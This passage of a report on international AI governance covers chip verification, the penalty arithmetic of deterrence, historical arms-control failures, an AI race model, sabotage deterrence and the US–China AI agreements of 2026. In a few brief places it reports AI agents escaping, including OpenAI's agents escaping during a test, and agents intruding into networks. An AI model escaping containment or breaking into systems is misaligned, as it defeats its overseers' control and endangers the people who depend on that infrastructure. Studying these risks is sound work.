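Members will also worry that inspectors could steal their secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each party could inspect a test's code before it ran on the other's private data, and afterwards saw only the result. The method uses confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it to keep out the United States or China. A stronger system might use a neutral data centre that both sides guard.

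It is uncertain how long it would take to develop reliable verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they have hardly begun. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that barely 50 people in the world were working on verification technology, even by an optimistic count. It expects that a reliable agreement today would require large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, and would depend heavily on governments' intelligence agencies. A new federation could therefore enforce a crude rule, such as closing the largest clusters, more easily than a licence that allows one kind of training and forbids another.

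Some of the tools may arrive sooner because the United States wants to stop smuggled chips from reaching China. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced chips and tell the American government if they suspect a prohibited user has them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. But the register would belong to the United States, so the other members of a federation would have to trust it or build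 their own.

Diplomacy can be slow even when the technology is simple. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China planned in September 2026 was still not working by mid-November, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly.

### How large the penalty has to be

An authority doesn't have to catch every cheat, provided the penalty makes up for the ones it misses. Suppose its inspectors, informants and intelligence sources together have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret project that takes three years. The project stays unseen with a probability of $0.7^3$, or 34%. If success is worth $G$ to the country, and discovery ends the project and brings a penalty $P$, cheating doesn't pay as long as

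$$0.66\,P > 0.34\,G.$$

The penalty therefore has to be more than about half the gain. For a yearly chance of discovery $d$ and a project that takes $T$ years, the general condition is

$$\frac{P}{G} > \frac{(1-d)^T}{1-(1-d)^T}.$$

A shorter project gives inspectors less time to find it, so deterring it takes a much larger penalty. The penalty also has to be larger if the country keeps what it gained, for instance because its engineers remember what they learned.

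| Length of the project | Chance that it stays unseen | Penalty needed if discovery removes the gain | Penalty needed if the country keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 17% | 0.2 times the gain | 1.2 times |
| Three years | 34% | 0.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Two years | 49% | 1.0 times | 2.0 times |
| One year | 70% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Six months | 84% | 5.1 times | 6.1 times |

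Better training methods could move a project down this table even if the treaty doesn't change. If work that used to take three years takes one, the authority has to either raise its yearly chance of discovering the project from 30% to 66% or more than quadruple the penalty.

The 30% is invented, but the chance of detection depends heavily on the number of independent sources. Six layers of verification that each had a 6% chance of finding the project in a given year would together have a 31% chance. The three that rely on people would have a 17% chance on their own. A three-year project would then go undetected 57% of the time, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.3 times the gain to deter it.

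False alarms limit how quickly the authority can act. Suppose 1% of members are cheating in a given year, and the authority's methods flag 30% of the cheats and 2% of the honest members. Only about 13% of the flagged members would be cheating. The authority should respond to an alarm with an urgent inspection, and penalize the member only if inspectors confirm a breach or the member refuses to let them in.

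A government that expects superintelligence to make it the strongest power in the world may not care about a fine, and the authority might be unable to collect one after the project had succeeded. Such a government would be deterred mainly by the chance that somebody finds the project and stops it early. The authority can also reduce $G$, the gain from cheating, by giving obedient members a share in the results of approved work, since a country is then tempted only by what it could gain beyond that share. Halving $G$ would also halve the penalty needed.

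### The Soviet Union and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States took charge of the treaty's official documents. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian research. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

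In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. Western governments understood the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited the illegal programme.

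The convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. At the 30% yearly chance of discovery in the example, a project would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long undetected, so the real yearly chance was probably far lower. It took a well-placed insider to confirm the project existed, because nobody had the right to investigate on site after an accident that killed dozens of people. A federation should therefore give its inspectors access after any suspicious accident, and arrange protection for informants before the first one comes forward.

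The penalty after discovery was also much too small to deter violations. The British and American governments raised the matter with Moscow in private, partly because they didn't want to endanger Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and other arms talks. An AI authority will face similar pressure to be lenient whenever it catches a member whose help it needs for something else.

### Iraq and the limits of a declared site

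Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. They found nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave them far wider powers, and they uncovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting for years.

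The earlier inspectors had done their job, which was to confirm that the declared material was still where it should be. The agency could ask for special inspections at other places, but it had never used this power to look for an undeclared site. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, though each country must accept the protocol separately.

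An AI authority could make the same mistake even if its register of declared data centres were perfect. Its inspectors need the right to see every part of declared sites and to visit undeclared ones at short notice, as they could under the challenge inspections in MIRI's agreement. The federation should make accepting these inspections a condition of membership, since a government that plans to cheat is unlikely to volunteer for them later.

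Inspectors used wide powers to dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme during the 1990s. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own searches found no revived programme either. An honest country gains little from admitting inspectors if its accusers can ignore the result, so the federation should also settle in advance what evidence closes a case.

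### France, Germany and the rules they had helped to write

When France and Germany broke the EU's limit on budget deficits, the breach was easy to detect because the figures were public. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of national income. Germany had pushed hardest for strict rules in the 1990s, when it expected other countries to break them. By 2003 both France and Germany were over the limit for the second year, and the European Commission recommended moving them a step closer to fines.

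On 25 November 2003 the finance ministers refused to adopt the Commission's recommendations on France and Germany. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. In the vote on Germany, France had 10 of the 60 available votes, and 21 were enough to block the recommendation. The ministers put the procedure on hold instead. The European Court of Justice ruled the next year that they had no right to suspend the procedure in this way, but that the rules didn't oblige them to adopt the Commission's recommendation. In 2005 the member states loosened the rules.

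Leniency had some economic justification, since both economies were weak and cutting spending might have made things worse. But smaller countries, such as Portugal, had made painful cuts to obey the same rules, and they had good reason to conclude that the limit applied mainly to them.

The EU later reversed the voting rule. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends against a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority votes to stop it. This is an improvement because it makes penalties harder to block. In a federation of nine that needs six votes to impose a penalty, four friends of the offender can block it. If the penalty applied automatically, six members would have to vote against it. A federation should also bar members with open cases from voting on each other's cases.

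Reversing the vote doesn't help if the officials who start the process are unwilling to penalize a member state. In 2016 the European Commission recommended cancelling fines for Spain and Portugal. That year its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said France had received leniency "because it is France". An AI authority could reduce this discretion by having independent inspectors determine whether a state has breached the decision and then applying penalties set in the treaty.

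The authority would still have to collect the penalty from a powerful government. One way is to make members pay a deposit when they join, so that the authority already holds the money. To deter a secret project worth \$100 billion, the deposit would have to be over \$52 billion if the project took three years, and over \$233 billion if it took one. Few governments would agree to the larger sum.

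Cutting off supplies is probably more realistic. Even the largest members depend on others for parts of the chip industry. For example, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make tools that chip factories need. Members could promise in the treaty to stop selling such equipment to any country that inspectors find in serious breach. The suppliers would lose a great deal of business by keeping that promise, so the federation should agree to share their losses before anyone knows which member will be the first to cheat.

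## Dealing with countries outside the federation

Countries outside the federation can build a system that its members have voted to forbid. Members would then share the danger anyway, so refusing to build looks less worthwhile the more likely it is that someone else will. So the federation has to influence governments it can't command. A simple model of an AI race helps explain what might make those governments slower or more careful.

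### A race in which the winner sets everyone's risk

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, whatever precautions the other teams took.

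A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters. When $\mu$ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by taking fewer safety precautions.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

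$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or the team takes full precautions if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, and a greater role for skill makes it safer.

Knowledge changes the teams' choices. A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second team:

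$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. At that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to overtake. The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas when $e = 1$.

| How much skill matters ($\mu$) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
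| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, when $\mu$, which measures how much skill matters, is 10, the risk in this case is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a weak, reckless team seldom beats four others.

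Enmity between teams has a large effect on the risk. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and full knowledge, halving enmity lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. If the teams know only their own capabilities, halving enmity lowers the risk only to 56%. Openness can therefore be safer than private knowledge between rivals with little enmity.

### How far to trust the model

These results depend on assuming a race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down, nobody can negotiate or drop out, and accidents happen only after somebody has won. But accidents can happen earlier, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Reliability may also help a developer, since customers and armies have little use for a system that disobeys them.

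Another assumption is that the danger falls on everybody. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe behaviour endangers only the player responsible, which fits a company with a faulty product better than a country whose AI could escape. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human players in a race where the risk was also limited in this way. They were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, but raising their own risk had no clear effect. The game was simple and the evidence is modest, but it suggests that seeing a rival act cautiously may influence a government more than another warning about the danger.

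The model gives the federation a reason to merge its members' projects. If four of five competitors combine, two teams remain, and with $\mu = 2$ and full knowledge the risk falls from 67% to 42%. If the four stop instead, the fifth has nobody to race and takes full precautions. A real government might still be careless, and the federation would have no say over how it used the AI.

### Sharing the benefits

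Countries outside a federation have less to fear from its success if they get some of the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study a similar idea, a promise by companies to share extremely large profits. The shares that Intelsat for AGI reserves for non-members could have the same effect.

How much the federation must promise an outside country depends on whether that country believes the promise. A country that gives itself a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and would spend 5 on the attempt, expects to gain 15, so a guaranteed 15 should be enough to keep it out of the race. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the federation will keep its word, the federation must promise 30. Such doubts would be reasonable, because a federation that already had superintelligence would no longer need other countries to hold back.

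Giving a country outside the federation its promised benefits early makes the federation's promise more believable, but can help that country build what it agreed not to. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Access to an AI model on the federation's own servers is safer to give than chips or model weights, because the federation can end it.

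Paying a country can still delay its project. In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, although the reactors fell far behind schedule. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A delay of eight years would be very valuable in AI. But if the federation paid only countries with a threatening project, others would have a reason to start one, so it should pay every country that accepts inspection.

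Some governments may want protection more than money. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing worries about American companies developing powerful cyber tools, refusing to share them, and leaving Chinese networks exposed. A federation could warn outsiders early about weaknesses in their networks and help repair them. It would have to share these warnings carefully, since attackers could also use a list of unrepaired weaknesses.

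### Withholding chips and trade

If methods improve threefold each year, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about two years to match what the leader can do today. Withholding chips can therefore slow a rival considerably. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

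These limits encourage China to make its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, reported few Chinese orders for the H200, though he thought China's chip industry was probably many years behind. Trump said that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Smuggling also weakens the limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, acknowledged in the Senate that certain Nvidia chips had been smuggled, according to a headline in Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

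An embargo can also help cause a war. In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of Japan's oil. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it soon seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan was already fighting a war of conquest in China, but the embargo gave its leaders a reason to act before their oil ran out. Taiwan could be a similar target, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it.

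To influence a rival's decision, the federation has to make clear what would end the embargo. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip controls out of its September talks with China about AI incidents. The controls may slow China down, but those talks gave it no way to get more chips by developing AI more cautiously. A federation could offer more computing power in return for caution, and could rent it out instead of selling the hardware. Renting would let the federation cut off access on the day a customer breaks the agreement, which it couldn't do with chips it had sold.

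### Keeping a lead

In the model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. A real leader might also be more willing to negotiate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

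Two rivals can't both follow this strategy, and each one's effort to get ahead gives the other a reason to hurry. Theft of the model's weights can also erase the lead in a day. And a government has to pause when it has the most to gain by continuing.

A federation can use a lead only if it has a leading developer, and it also has to know how large the lead is. Suppose its spies estimate 12 months, and their error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. A 12-month pause then has a 50% chance of outlasting the lead, and a six-month pause has a 16% chance. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by several years, so a federation that relies on a lead should plan to use only part of it.

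### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter countries from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country close to sole control endangers all the others, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks against data centres and power stations, and finally bomb the buildings. Expecting this should deter every government from trying. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

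The case for threatening to sabotage another country's AI project is that data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, and that the federation can make the threat without a treaty. The threat could also make a treaty more attractive, since a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors confirm that its project is harmless.

Critics doubt that governments could see the danger in time. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that counting chips and data centres can miss a breakthrough in methods. David Abecassis of MIRI (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, argues that deterrence needs a clearer line than the original proposal draws. To carry out the threat, a government would also have to strike first on the basis of an intelligence estimate, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody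 would notice.

Sabotage may only delay a project or cause it to continue in secret. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, where inspectors later found traces of a secret programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack led Iraq to begin a determined covert effort to build a nuclear bomb. An AI developer can recover more easily from damage to a data centre if it has kept a copy of the model's weights elsewhere.

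A federation also has to worry about the unilateralist's curse, because several of its members could probably carry out a cyberattack alone. If nine members each have an independent 2% chance a year of mistaking a harmless foreign project for a dangerous one and attacking it, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 17% a year. The treaty should therefore forbid members to sabotage outsiders on their own. Even a collective attack could start a war, so it makes sense only as a last resort, when members have strong evidence that a project could cause a catastrophe.

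Deterrence also doesn't make the technology safer once somebody builds it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb, it tried to bring every country under one nuclear authority. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Most of it came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal oversaw and Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape. Baruch added a demand that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union with a plan that put disarmament first.

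| | American plan | First Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work, such as making bomb material | An international authority owns or manages it | National governments keep it |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up in stages, after controls are working | Every country destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Inspection | The authority can inspect from the start | A later agreement would settle controls |
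| Punishment | No veto | National laws, and a Security Council that keeps the veto |

Soviet officials objected that foreign inspectors would intrude on their country's economy and that the United States and its friends would have a majority in the authority. The order of the steps was at least as serious a problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs and no date for giving them up. The United States also carried out two atomic tests in the Pacific in July, during the negotiations.

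On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved little, because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union. Talks continued until 1948 but failed.

Some Americans blamed Baruch. Acheson thought the veto demand was a mistake, because seizing the authority's plants would alert other countries, which could respond whatever the Security Council did. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to stop it and admit inspectors in return for a promise. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required, which seems the best explanation. Dropping the veto demand would have removed one Soviet objection but left the two largest, which were to inspection and the order of the steps.

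A federation would put China in much the same position if it asked China to stop development and admit inspectors while members kept training larger models. The federation could improve its chances of reaching an agreement by pausing its own largest training runs on the day inspections begin and dividing the rest of the agreement into small steps that both sides take together. Either side could then withdraw without having given up much more than the other.

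### What the United States and China have agreed

The agreements of 2026 are mostly about sharing information. In September the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but by mid-November the channel was still not working. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

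The published wording doesn't define "incident". The investor Stephen Wu noted before the November meeting that it could mean a stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how the American or Chinese government would convince the other that an intrusion by agents into sensitive infrastructure wasn't deliberate. A working channel would at least give them a way to begin discussing it.

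Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* adds that the leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations in general. The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, but VOA found this in none of the written statements from the talks.

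According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor that understanding. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that it isn't clear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

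Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. The day before, he had told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. These statements are compatible if the guardrails are a deal between two governments, but they leave little room for a central authority. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

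On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect infrastructure such as ports and power supplies. All of them belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for technology supply chains. When the State Department launched the group, it said the group wasn't meant to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings".

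| Step in 2026 | What is in writing | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and dialogue (September) | Statements by both governments | None |
| San Francisco Declaration (15 November) | A declaration by ten countries | None |
| American chip rules (16 November) | American regulations | Indirect, since Chinese companies get less computing power |
| Human control of major military operations (announced 20 November) | Only a general Chinese statement about human control | None, since it concerns how armies use AI |
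| "Joint guardrails" (announced 20 November) | Nothing yet | Unknown |

Exchanging information is useful even without a limit, but the race model gives a reason to be careful about which information to share. A report of an escaped agent helps the other side prevent the same accident. Bessent also wanted the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models, which would help both find dangerous behaviour. The test results are more sensitive, because a government could learn from them that its rival is only slightly ahead, which is when cutting corners is most tempting. The governments could share test methods and accident reports now, and disclose detailed capability scores only to inspectors under a later agreement.

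That agreement would need a threshold for dangerous development, a way to check whether a country has crossed it and a penalty for doing so. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In the meantime, a federation could ask to join the incident channel, since its members' networks are exposed to other countries' AI agents, as Australia's were.
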